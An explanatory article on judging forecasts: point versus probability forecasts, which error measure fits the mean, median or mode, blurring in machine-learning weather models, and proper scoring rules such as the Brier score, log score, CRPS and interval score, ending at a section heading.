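# Can a forecast that covers every outcome be called successful? Judging point predictions and probability forecasts

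## What a point forecast and a probability forecast each claim

A forecast is a statement about something nobody has yet observed, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the winner of an election. Forecasters issue two main kinds. A point forecast names a single value or outcome, such as 12 millimetres of rain or a win for a particular candidate. A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, for example a 70 per cent chance of rain and a 30 per cent chance of none. Meteorologists use the term "forecast verification" for the field of judging forecasts against what happened.

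Point forecasts are easier to check than probability forecasts. As the statistician David Spiegelhalter writes in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, anyone can measure the temperature, wind speed or amount of rain and compare the result with the forecast. No instrument measures the probability of rain, and we can only observe whether it rains.

If a forecast gives some chance to every outcome, it is unclear what could count against it, and people who use forecasts keep running into this puzzle. In a comment on *Details on the August 7th ENSO Discussion*, a page about the Pacific warming known as El Niño, a reader asked whether a forecaster who deals in probabilities "can NEVER be WRONG". If a forecaster gives El Niño a 95 per cent chance and it fails to arrive, the forecaster can point to the remaining 5 per cent. Days before the American election of 2016, somebody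 asked the philosopher Allen Stairs the same question about a forecaster who gives Donald Trump a 99 per cent chance and then sees Hillary Clinton win. Stairs (2016) agreed that such a result would not contradict the forecast, since "very probably not" does not entail "not", but added that this is no reason to ignore probabilities. Kay went further in *Spotting a banking crisis is not like predicting the weather*, arguing that nobody can ever know whether a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain was accurate, because both rain and no rain fit it.

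### The forms a forecast takes

*Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods, describes a point forecast as a single deterministic estimate for each future moment, such as "twelve millimetres tomorrow". In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that forecasts ought to be probabilistic because the future is uncertain, but he accepts that many practical situations require a single number. Some decisions, markets and reporting rules need one, and sometimes the reason is tradition.

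A range gives a lower and an upper limit, such as "between 5 and 20 millimetres", but doesn't specify how often the forecaster expects to miss. A range with a stated probability of containing the outcome is called a prediction interval. Besher and colleagues describe a simple way to make one, which is to add and subtract a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of past errors from the point forecast. If the multiple is 1.5 and the errors follow a bell curve, the interval should contain about 86 per cent of outcomes. The forecaster therefore expects to miss about one time in seven, so a single miss doesn't show that the forecast was bad.

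A probability forecast gives a probability for every possible outcome, and the full set of probabilities is its distribution. For example, "none 70 per cent, light 20, moderate 8, heavy 2" is a distribution over four bands of rainfall. Anyone who has the distribution can derive a point forecast or an interval from it, but can't recover the distribution from either one. A forecast of "12 millimetres" doesn't show how likely 40 would be.

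An ensemble is a set of simulations whose spread should represent the uncertainty. If a weather service runs its model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, and rain falls in 35 of the runs, the ensemble gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Ensembles can also be made without a weather model. One method in the same survey adds an error, drawn at random from the forecaster's past errors, to an ordinary point forecast, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible futures.

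Unlike all of these, a scenario makes no claim about what will happen. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, defines a scenario as a believable, internally consistent picture of one way the world might turn out. One example is "the climate of 2100 if emissions halve by 2050". The preface to a later workshop report (IPCC, 2023) states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Whether a scenario comes about therefore doesn't make it a successful or failed forecast.

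### Three forecasts of tomorrow's rain

Suppose that tomorrow's rain must fall in one of four bands, and that three forecasters have given their views.

| Forecaster | None | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| C | "None" | – | – | – |

C is right if the day stays dry and wrong if any rain falls. A and B can't be judged right or wrong in this way, because neither said which band would occur and both gave every band a probability above zero. OnlineStatBook's *Remarks on the Concept of "Probability"* makes the same point about a forecaster who announces a 10 per cent chance of rain before it rains on a picnic: she would have been flatly wrong only if she had put the chance at zero.

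Professional forecasters do not call a probability forecast right or wrong because of one outcome, even a favourable one. In December 2011 the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) gave a 75 per cent chance of above-normal rain over parts of the Philippines for the following January to March. Storms then brought about eight inches (85 per cent) more rain than usual. In *The Truth About Verification*, IRI declined to call its forecast right. It would also have declined to call the forecast wrong if rainfall had been eight inches below normal, because the forecast left a 25 per cent chance of normal or below-normal rain.

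Mason and Weigel (2009), in *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes*, report that specialists consider "correct or incorrect" to be "a badly formulated question to start with" when asked of a probability forecast. They acknowledge that forecasters tend to answer it with a string of apologies before giving any figure, and that the public may conclude the experts are confusing the issue to hide how bad the forecasts are. That suspicion would be fair if the experts offered no alternative question, but they ask instead whether the forecast was good.

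Even for yes-or-no forecasts, being right often is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Mason and Weigel cite Finley's tornado forecasts, which matched events almost 97 per cent of the time. Tornadoes are so rare that a forecaster who never predicted one would have scored higher still. The US Climate Prediction Center's three-month outlooks, by contrast, show skill despite accuracy rates of around 40 per cent or less. The number of right answers depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the forecaster's ability, so C could be right almost every night in a desert without being any more skilful.

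JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide written by meteorologists, summarises three senses of a "good" forecast that the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated in a 1993 essay. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement, so B's forecast is consistent if B really believes 70, 20, 8 and 2. Quality is agreement between the forecast and what happened. Value is how much the forecast helps somebody make a decision. A forecast can be good in one sense but not another. The guide's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but hardly any value.

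The puzzle concerns success in the sense of quality, and A and B can clearly be compared on that. If tomorrow is dry, B will have given the actual outcome a probability of 70 per cent and A only 25. If it rains heavily, B will have given that outcome 2 per cent and A again 25. A scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, measures those differences.

A's three wet bands add up to a 75 per cent chance of rain, against B's 30, which is quite a bold claim in a dry climate. That figure depends partly on an arbitrary choice of bands. With only two, "rain" and "no rain", an even split would have given a 50 per cent chance of rain. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) makes the general point with two tossed coins. There are three possible results if we count only the number of heads, but four if we record the coins in order. The theory of equally likely cases doesn't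 specify which list to divide evenly, so an even spread over every outcome is one particular set of odds and can be a poor choice.

### Three ways to leave nothing out

People who say a forecast "covers every outcome" can mean at least three different things, and much of the confusion about whether such forecasts can fail comes from treating these meanings as the same.

One way to cover every outcome is with a single distribution that puts some weight everywhere, like A's or B's. This is legitimate because, in the standard mathematics of probability, the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out. A forecaster who gives a band no weight is claiming that it has no chance. A complete distribution can still make a strong claim. *Why do ENSO forecasts use probabilities* explains that El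 Niño forecasts divide the future into El Niño, its cold counterpart La Niña, and neutral, and that the three probabilities must add up to 100 per cent because no other outcome is possible. One forecast made in June gave El Niño a 69 per cent chance for the June-to-August season, compared with a historical frequency of 26 per cent at that time of year, so the forecasters were claiming that El Niño was much more likely than usual. A distribution should be judged by how much weight it put on what happened, compared with the weight that a rival or the historical frequencies put there.

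A range can also be too wide to miss, such as "between 0 and 500 millimetres tomorrow". By the test applied to C, this forecast is right every day in most places on earth. It is right because it is so wide, so the test has to consider the width of the range as well as whether the outcome falls inside it. A stated probability makes the fault easier to detect. If a forecaster calls such ranges 80 per cent intervals and none of them misses over many years, they are too wide for that label.

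Several separate forecasts can also cover every possible outcome between them. If four people each name a different band for tomorrow, and the four bands cover every possibility, it is certain in advance that one person will be right and three will be wrong. Only one forecast matches the outcome, so each has to be judged separately, and it matters whether anyone picked out the correct one beforehand.

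A's forecast resembles the four people's predictions, since both mention every band once and favour none. But A is judged on all four numbers every day that A forecasts, and will look worse than B if most of those days turn out dry. The four people have no joint forecast to judge. An ensemble can be used in either way. When a weather service publishes the share of runs with rain, it is using the runs as one probability forecast. Anyone who later picks out the run that matched and calls it a successful prediction is treating them as a collection of separate point forecasts.

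### What the number stands for

*What are we weighting for* (2020) raises a question about the forecast "a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow". Tomorrow happens only once, so in 70 per cent of what will it rain? Philosophers have many answers, two of which matter for judging forecasts.

A 70 per cent chance of rain may be a long-run frequency, meaning that rain follows on 70 of every 100 days with conditions like today's. Before computer models, forecasters worked much like this, comparing the day's wind and pressure with old records to see what weather had followed. Weather services now often run many simulations and count how many produce rain, instead of counting past days. The 70 per cent then describes the model's simulations, and forecasters need to check it against real weather.

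Alternatively, the number is a degree of belief, meaning how confident the forecaster is. The usual way to define it is with a bet. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a forecaster believes in rain to degree 70 per cent if 70 pence is the price at which he or she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Dawid stresses that such a probability depends on the person and the information that person has. Another forecaster, or the same one with new data, may honestly give a different figure.

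Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, holds that how we should test a probability statement depends on what it means. If it states a frequency, we test it by counting outcomes over many days. If it states a belief, we can look at the bets the forecaster would have accepted on a single day. B would have sold a ticket paying £1 in the event of heavy rain for 2 pence, and A would have charged 25 pence, so in a downpour B loses 98 pence and A loses 75. B's larger loss does not prove that B was wrong, since events with a 2 per cent chance do occur, but it answers the complaint that one outcome fits the forecast as well as another.

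Neither reading supplies a "true" probability to compare with the forecast. *probability prediction and 24* (julesandjames, 2006) describes two forecasters who give a 70 and a 90 per cent chance of rain for the same day, and whose forecasts both prove accurate on average. Both may be right over their whole records. But on the days when one said 70 and the other said 90, the share of days with rain cannot be close to both figures. Vovk discusses a similar principle, called Jeffreys's law. If two people both succeed at forecasting the same events with probabilities, their figures can't differ by much.

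Some events belong to no obvious series of similar events. Dawid quotes Barack Obama, who said in an interview after the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden that it had been "still a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there at all. The raid was a single event, so the 55 per cent can't come from counting similar raids. Spiegelhalter favours a reading of probability that avoids this problem, which he finds in an early definition by Alan Turing. Under this reading, a forecaster's judgements are grouped by the probability attached to them, whatever their subject, and events judged 55 per cent likely should happen 55 per cent of the time. The raid is then grouped with every other question that the same advisers put at 55 per cent, and their judgement can be checked against a long enough record.

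## Judging a single number: mean, median, mode and the error measure that fits each

A forecaster who has a whole distribution but must publish a single number usually chooses the mean, the median or the mode. The mean is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the halfway point of the distribution, and the mode is the most likely outcome. When a distribution is symmetrical with one peak, all three are the same number. Rainfall, share prices and many other quantities have lopsided distributions, in which the three can be far apart. Which one looks best then depends on the error measure.

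### One distribution, several good forecasts

Suppose tomorrow's rain will be 1, 2 or 10 millimetres, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The mean is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4. The median is 2, because the chance of less than 2 millimetres (40 per cent) and the chance of more (30 per cent) are both below a half. The mode is 1.

The absolute error of a forecast is the gap between it and the outcome, and the squared error is that gap multiplied by itself. Hit-or-miss scoring counts only whether the forecast was exactly right. A forecast of 4 will miss by 3, 2 or 6 millimetres, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so its expected squared error is 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 36, or 15.6. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

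| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of an exact hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (mean) | 15.6 | 3.6 | 0% |
| 2 (median) | 19.6 | 2.8 | 30% |
| 1 (mode) | 24.6 | 3.0 | 40% |

The mean minimizes expected squared error, the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the mode has the best chance of being exactly right. Three forecasters who agree completely about tomorrow's weather could therefore each publish a different one of these numbers. The mean here, 4 millimetres, is certain to be wrong because it is not a possible amount.

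The mean has the lowest expected squared error because the expected squared error of any forecast is the sum of two parts. One is the variance of the distribution, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. It is 15.6 here, and no forecast can reduce it. The other is the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. This adds 4 for the median, which is 2 millimetres from the mean, and 9 for the mode, which is 3 millimetres away.

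Under absolute error, the best forecast depends on how much probability lies on each side of it. Raising the forecast from 1 to 2 brings it a millimetre closer to outcomes with 60 per cent of the probability and takes it a millimetre further from an outcome with 40 per cent, so the expected error falls by 0.2. Raising it again from 2 to 4 takes it 2 millimetres further from outcomes with 70 per cent of the probability and brings it 2 millimetres closer to the other 30 per cent, so the expected error rises by 0.8. The size of the largest outcome doesn't affect the best forecast. If the wettest possibility were 100 millimetres instead of 10, the median would still be 2, but the mean would rise to 31.

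Even 10 can be the right number to publish. If the penalty to a flood planner for each millimetre of underestimate is nine times the penalty for each millimetre of overestimate, 10 has the lowest expected penalty. When penalties are unequal in this way, the best forecast is a quantile, a value that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding. A nine-to-one ratio gives the 90 per cent quantile, and equal penalties give the median.

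### Telling the forecaster what is wanted

Gneiting concludes that a point forecast can be judged fairly only if the forecaster knows beforehand either which feature of the distribution the user wants, such as the mean, or which error measure the user will apply. If the user names a feature, the error measure must reward forecasts of that feature. If the user announces the error measure instead, the forecaster can work out the best number to report.

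His demonstration uses simulated daily prices of a volatile asset, with 100,000 forecasts from each of three forecasters. The statistician knows the process behind the prices and always gives the true mean for the next day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician is the most skilled and has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. Absolute error is lowest on average when the forecast is the median, and the prices are so lopsided that their true median is less than half their mean. The optimist has the lowest relative error of the three, which is the size of the miss divided by the forecast. Gneiting then adds a fourth forecaster, Mr Bayes, who has the statistician's knowledge and also knows the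 error measure in advance. Mr Bayes cuts the absolute error to 0.86 and has the best relative error too.

Some popular error measures favour forecasts that few users would want. Absolute percentage error divides the size of the error by the outcome, and in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting lists, between 44 and 52 per cent of respondents used it. For quantities that can't be negative, a forecast that is too low is out by at most 100 per cent, while one that is too high can be out by several hundred per cent. In the rain example, the expected percentage error is 42 per cent for a forecast of 1, 64 per cent for a forecast of 2 and 168 per cent for a forecast of 4. If managers judge a sales department this way, the department has a reason to forecast low. In the simulation, the best strategy was to forecast a price as close to zero as possible.

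Gneiting accepts judging a single number by several error measures only if they all reward the same feature. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census by both squared error and absolute percentage error. Gneiting calls this an impossible task for the staff, because no single estimate can be designed to do best on both. When measures reward different features, he suggests letting entrants in forecasting competitions submit a different number for each measure.

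Users often specify neither the feature they want nor the error measure. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who noted in 2009 that people ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without defining "best". Some forecasters may respond with a mean, and others with a median or a mode. A ranking of their answers by any single measure then partly reflects how each forecaster understood the question.

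### Why the mode is harder to score

Under hit-or-miss scoring, the best forecast of a count, such as goals or electoral votes, is the mode. The method fails for a quantity on a continuous scale, such as rainfall measured with unlimited precision. Any exact value has a probability of zero, so all forecasts are certain to miss and they all score the same.

An obvious fix is to count a forecast as a hit if it comes within, say, half a millimetre of the outcome. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the one-millimetre window most likely to contain the outcome, which may be far from the mode. For example, a distribution can have a tall, very narrow spike with little probability and a lower, broader hump containing most of it. The mode is at the top of the spike, but the best window is on the hump.

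Gneiting did not know whether some other measure would work for the mode. Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that none does if the distribution may have any shape. His proof relied on spikes so thin that no number of observations could guarantee one near the mode. Real quantities seldom behave like that, so the result seemed to have little practical importance. But in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved the same thing for smooth distributions with only one peak.

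Their proof compares two distributions of rainfall that are almost flat between 0 and 10 millimetres, one with a very slight peak at 3 and the other with a very slight peak at 7. A measure that identified the mode would have to give a forecast of 3 the better expected score under the first distribution and a forecast of 7 under the second. As both distributions become flatter, they approach the same completely flat one, so the two forecasts must have equal average scores over the whole range from 0 to 10. Repeating the argument on other ranges shows that 3 and 7 must receive the same score for practically every individual outcome, so the measure can't distinguish a good forecast from a bad one.

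Other features also lack a matching error measure, but some can be scored indirectly. No measure rewards an honest forecast of the variance, for example, but anyone can calculate the variance from the mean and the mean of the squares, which can both be scored. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, showed that the mode can't be scored indirectly either. These proofs all concern distributions in general. A user who knows that a distribution is symmetrical with a single peak can use squared error, because the mode then equals the mean.

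Users who want something like a most likely value can ask for the modal interval, which is the interval of a fixed width that is most likely to contain the outcome. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that hit-or-miss scoring works for this interval and that essentially no other measure does. A judge can therefore fairly score a forecast of the most likely 5-millimetre band, but not a forecast of the most likely exact amount.

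### Two numbers from one election forecast

The mode can be scored in American presidential elections because electoral votes are whole numbers. States award them mostly in large blocks, so some totals are fairly likely and others almost impossible. *Presidential prediction 2012* (Wang, 2012), published on election day, gave two point forecasts from the same distribution. The mode was 303 electoral votes for Barack Obama, with a 22 per cent chance of being exactly right. The median was 305, which Wang called "almost guaranteed to be off" because few combinations of states add up to 305.

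Obama won 332 electoral votes, so both of Wang's numbers were wrong as exact predictions. The median did slightly better on absolute error, missing by 27 votes against 29 for the mode, although Wang had been nearly certain that the median would be wrong. The 29 votes between 303 and 332 were Florida's, which Wang had given to Mitt Romney while describing the choice as a coin toss. Anyone who judged Wang on 303 alone would also overlook that he had named 332 as the next most likely result.

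Ebanks, Katz and King, in *ElectIt*, their forecast page for the 2026 congressional elections, warn readers not to "bet on (or evaluate) point estimates" without the accompanying uncertainty estimates. The page gives a median of 239 Democratic House seats, but only for a scenario in which the national vote almost exactly matches the model's prediction. The forecasters gave that scenario a 13 per cent chance. Two days after the vote, Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reported that the Democrats had won or were on course to win between 255 and 260 seats. Comparing that total with 239 would treat the median for one scenario as the forecast for all of them.

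### Weather models that blur storms

Developers train a machine-learning weather model on decades of past weather, adjusting it to minimise some error measure. Many of the first successful models used squared error, which pushes a model towards the mean of all the ways the weather might develop, and the mean of many possible storms doesn't look like a storm.

Suppose that a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of four towns, each equally likely, and none on the others. A sharp forecast that names one town has a one-in-four chance of being perfect. If it names the wrong town, it is 40 millimetres out both there and where the storm went, for a total squared error of 3,200. Its expected error is therefore 2,400. A forecast of no rain anywhere scores 1,600, and a forecast of 10 millimetres in every town scores 1,200. The forecast with the lowest expected error thus shows light rain everywhere,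 which everybody knows will not happen, and missing the storm altogether gives a smaller error than putting it in the wrong town.

Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much blurring it encourages. If the real variation has size 1, the forecast variation has size σ, and the correlation between them is ρ, then the expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ. This is smallest when σ equals ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a model gets its lowest expected squared error, 0.75, by showing weather features at half their real strength. Showing them at full strength gives an error of 1, the same as a forecast with no features. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so they fade first.

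GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, shows the effect. Its five-day forecast placed Hurricane Ian of September 2022 within about 125 kilometres of its actual position but made the storm far too weak. Subich and colleagues briefly retrained the model with a modified error measure that scores the strength of features separately from their position. The new version forecast the strength of tropical cyclones much better and their positions just as well. They also report that the model's effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which it behaves realistically, improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the first figure is the scale at which the old model loses detail and the second is the scale at which the new one begins to add spurious detail.

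*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten machine-learning weather models from 30 starting dates. The seven trained to minimize squared error all lost fine detail as they forecast further ahead, despite very different internal designs. They typically retained less than half of the real variation at scales of about 500 kilometres by day 5, and at about 1,300 kilometres by day 15. AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, which were trained on a score for whole distributions, kept nearly all of the detail. So did Atlas, which is trained to generate random examples of possible weather, though it also added some noise.

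The ten models also differ in their data and training, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the error measure. Its best evidence comes from AIFS and AIFS-ENS, two models from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that have the same design, size and main data sources but were trained with different error measures. An earlier ECMWF paper, *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), found that the squared-error version loses small-scale detail between day 1 and day 10, while the individual forecasts in the ensemble version keep a realistic amount. This finding and the GraphCast experiment make the error measure the most likely cause of the blurring.

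A blurred forecast is still useful to someone who wants the mean. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the squared-error version predicts fewer episodes of heavy rain than ECMWF's physics-based model, but is more often right when it does predict one. Blurring causes problems when users read the map as a picture of what the weather will look like, or when researchers compare machine-learning and physics-based models by squared error alone. Physics-based models produce sharp storms and incur the full double penalty, so part of the machine-learning models' advantage may come from blurring. For a fairer comparison, *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) proposes converting the output of both kinds of model into probability forecasts and scoring those.

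### What a missed point forecast shows

A point forecast can miss even when the distribution behind it is sound. In the rain example, a forecaster who publishes the mean is certain to miss, and one who publishes the mode expects to miss 60 per cent of the time. Wang gave his forecast of 303 a 78 per cent chance of being wrong. If a miss was that likely under the forecaster's own distribution, it gives little reason to doubt the distribution.

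The size of a miss is more informative, but only when compared with the spread the forecaster expected. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026), published in August, gave a median of 230 Democratic House seats and a range of 211 to 253. Nobody could reasonably fault it for missing the exact total, but a result of 255 or more is above the range and counts against the August distribution. How much it counts depends on how often the forecasters expected results outside the range. If they had published only the median, readers could not have told whether a miss of at least 25 seats was ordinary or very surprising. Another forecaster with the same median and a range of 225 to 235 would have made the same error on the point forecast, but with a much worse distribution.

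A long series of misses can reveal a fault that a single miss can't. Outcomes should fall above a forecaster's medians about half the time, and the errors around a forecaster's means should average roughly zero. If rainfall exceeds the median on 80 days out of 100, the medians are almost certainly too low. A forecaster can place every median correctly and still badly misjudge the chance of a flood, because the median doesn't determine the rest of the distribution. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler also proved that no test of this kind exists for the mode of a continuous quantity, so anyone checking a forecast of the mode needs the distribution it came from.

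## Scoring a whole distribution by the weight it gave to what happened

A complete probability forecast always covers the outcome, so scoring rules give credit only for how much weight the forecaster put on that outcome. Forecasters usually write these rules as penalties, so lower scores are better.

### The Brier score and the log score

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

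Brier score = (p − x)²

A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. With more than two outcomes, the score is the sum of the squared differences for all of them. On a dry day, forecaster B, who gave the four bands of rain 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent, scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.08² + 0.02², or about 0.14. Forecaster A, who gave each band 25 per cent, scores 0.75 whatever happens.

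The log score uses only the probability given to the outcome that occurred:

log score = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

With logarithms to base 2, the score is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability given to what happened adds one bit. If that probability was 100 per cent, the score is 0. At 50 per cent it is 1 bit, at 25 per cent it is 2, and at 0 per cent it is infinite. The table shows the log scores for tomorrow's rain, treating C's forecast of "none" as a probability of 100 per cent.

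| Forecaster | None | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Average if B's probabilities are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.51 | 2.32 | 3.64 | 5.64 | 1.23 |
| C | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

A scores better than B if light rain falls, and much better if heavy rain falls. A's vague forecast never scores very badly or very well. Over 100 days on which B's probabilities are true, A's penalties total 200 bits and B's about 123. B does worse than A on the 30 or so days with rain, but its penalty is about 1.5 bits smaller than A's on each of the 70 or so dry days.

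### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting something other than what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every dishonest report has a worse expected score than the honest one.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but reports p. The forecaster expects a score of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, which gives an average of

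q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report doesn't affect the last term, and the squared gap between p and q is smallest when they are equal. The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), is lowest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which happens only when p = q.

Without the squaring, the penalty would be the plain distance between p and x, which rewards exaggeration, as Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. A forecaster who believes in a 70 per cent chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, for reporting it, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain of rain. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event more likely than not minimises the expected penalty by reporting 100 per cent, and anyone who thinks it less likely does so by reporting zero, so every probability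 forecast would become a point forecast. Under the Brier score, claiming certainty in the same example raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar fault in the predictive model choice criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. It adds the squared error of the forecast's mean to the variance that the forecast states, and lower scores are better. Forecasters can't reduce the randomness of the outcome, but they can reduce the stated variance to zero by pretending to be certain of the mean, so their best strategy is to hide all uncertainty.

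### Where the two scores disagree

The Brier and log scores both reward honest forecasts, but they can rank the same forecasters differently. If B's probabilities are true, the average Brier scores over the four bands are 0.46 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.75 for A. Lower scores are better, so C beats A. Under the log score, however, a single wet day puts C last permanently. The Brier score limits the penalty because no forecast can score worse than 2, even if it was certain and wrong.

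The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2 per cent chance, another gives it 0.02 per cent, and it happens. Their yes-or-no Brier scores are 0.96 and 1.00, while their log scores are 5.6 and 12.3 bits. Which score is better depends on how people use the forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Mark Schervish that a proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted combination of the losses from many decisions, each with its own probability threshold for acting. A family may cancel a picnic when the chance of rain passes 50 per cent, while a dam operator may act on a 1 per cent chance of a flood. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold of 1 per cent about 25 times the weight of one at 50 per cent, so it suits users who must act on unlikely dangers.

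Unlike the log score, the Brier score also depends on how a forecaster divides the remaining weight among the outcomes that did not happen. Suppose light rain falls. B gave it 20 per cent, and so did a fourth forecaster, who divided the other 80 per cent evenly among the remaining bands. Both have a log score of 2.32 bits, but B has the worse Brier score, at 1.14 against 0.85, because B put 70 per cent on a single wrong band.

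The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that when scientists reach a final conclusion, only the probability they gave to the true value, or to a small interval around it, should matter. He proved that, under some technical conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score for continuous quantities that works this way. Atmospheric scientists have disagreed, because a forecast that put most of its weight close to the outcome seems better than one that put it far away. Suppose two forecasters each give heavy rain a 10 per cent chance, but one puts the remaining 90 per cent on moderate rain and the other puts it on no rain. If heavy rain falls, both get the same log score and the same Brier score.

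### Giving credit for a near miss

The ranked probability score fixes this by splitting the forecast into yes-or-no questions and adding up the Brier scores for the answers. Here there are three questions: will there be no rain, at most light rain, at most moderate rain? In the example, the forecaster who favoured moderate rain was badly wrong on only the last question and scored 0.81, while the one who favoured a dry day was badly wrong on all three and scored 2.43.

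For a quantity such as millimetres of rain, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same at every possible threshold. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than x, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is no greater than x and 0 otherwise. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

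Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E means the average over draws. The formula takes the average distance between a draw and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between two draws. A forecast with a wide spread has many draws far from the outcome, and the subtraction offsets only part of that distance.

The earlier distribution gave 1, 2 and 10 millimetres of rain probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. Its CRPS is 1.08 if 1 millimetre falls, 0.88 if 2 fall and 4.08 if 10 fall. Weighted by those probabilities, the average is 1.92 millimetres. For a point forecast, X and X′ are the same number, so the CRPS is the absolute error. The best point forecast on that measure is the median, 2 millimetres, which has an average error of 2.8. The point forecast scores better when 2 millimetres fall, because its error is zero, but the whole distribution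 has a better expected score.

### Charging a range for its width

Some forecasters publish only a prediction interval. The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to work from 1968 and 1972, charges for the width of the range and adds a penalty for a miss:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside.

The symbol α stands for the chance of a miss that the forecaster allows. For a 90 per cent interval it is 0.1, so each millimetre outside the range adds a penalty of 20.

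The penalty for a range of 0 to 100 millimetres is 100 every day, provided that no more than 100 millimetres fall. The penalty for a range of 20 to 40 is 20 when it contains the outcome. If 45 millimetres fall, the penalty rises to 20 plus 20 × 5, or 120, which is worse than the wide range's 100. But if every miss were by 5 millimetres, the narrow range would have to miss on more than 80 per cent of days before its average penalty was higher than the wide range's.

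The factor of 20 also gives forecasters a reason to choose the right width. Raising the upper end by one millimetre adds 1 to the penalty every day and removes 20 on each day when the outcome lies above it. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of such an outcome is above 1 in 20. The best range therefore leaves a 5 per cent chance of an outcome beyond each end.

Gneiting and Raftery tested three ways of making 95 per cent intervals, with 100,000 forecasts each, on an artificial series that is much more uncertain at some times than at others. One method used the true distribution for each step. Another used only the long-run distribution, so its interval never changed. The third minimized the average width while still containing 95 per cent of outcomes. All three contained the outcome about 95 per cent of the time, and the third had the narrowest intervals, averaging 3.79 wide against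 4.00 for the true distribution. It would rank first on coverage and width alone, even though it kept its average width down by shrinking its intervals to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. Converted to the penalty form above, the average scores were about 4.8 for the true distribution, 5.2 for the narrowest intervals and 7.9 for the unchanging ones.

Epidemiologists adopted this approach during the COVID-19 pandemic, when teams sent forecasts of cases and deaths to a shared collection as sets of intervals. They couldn't use the log score because it needs a full distribution. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) recommended the weighted interval score, which combines the scores of several intervals and approximates the CRPS. It also separates the penalty for wide intervals from the penalties for forecasting too high and too low,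 so a team can see what to correct. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the score the "de facto standard" in the field.

### Skill as improvement over a base-rate forecast

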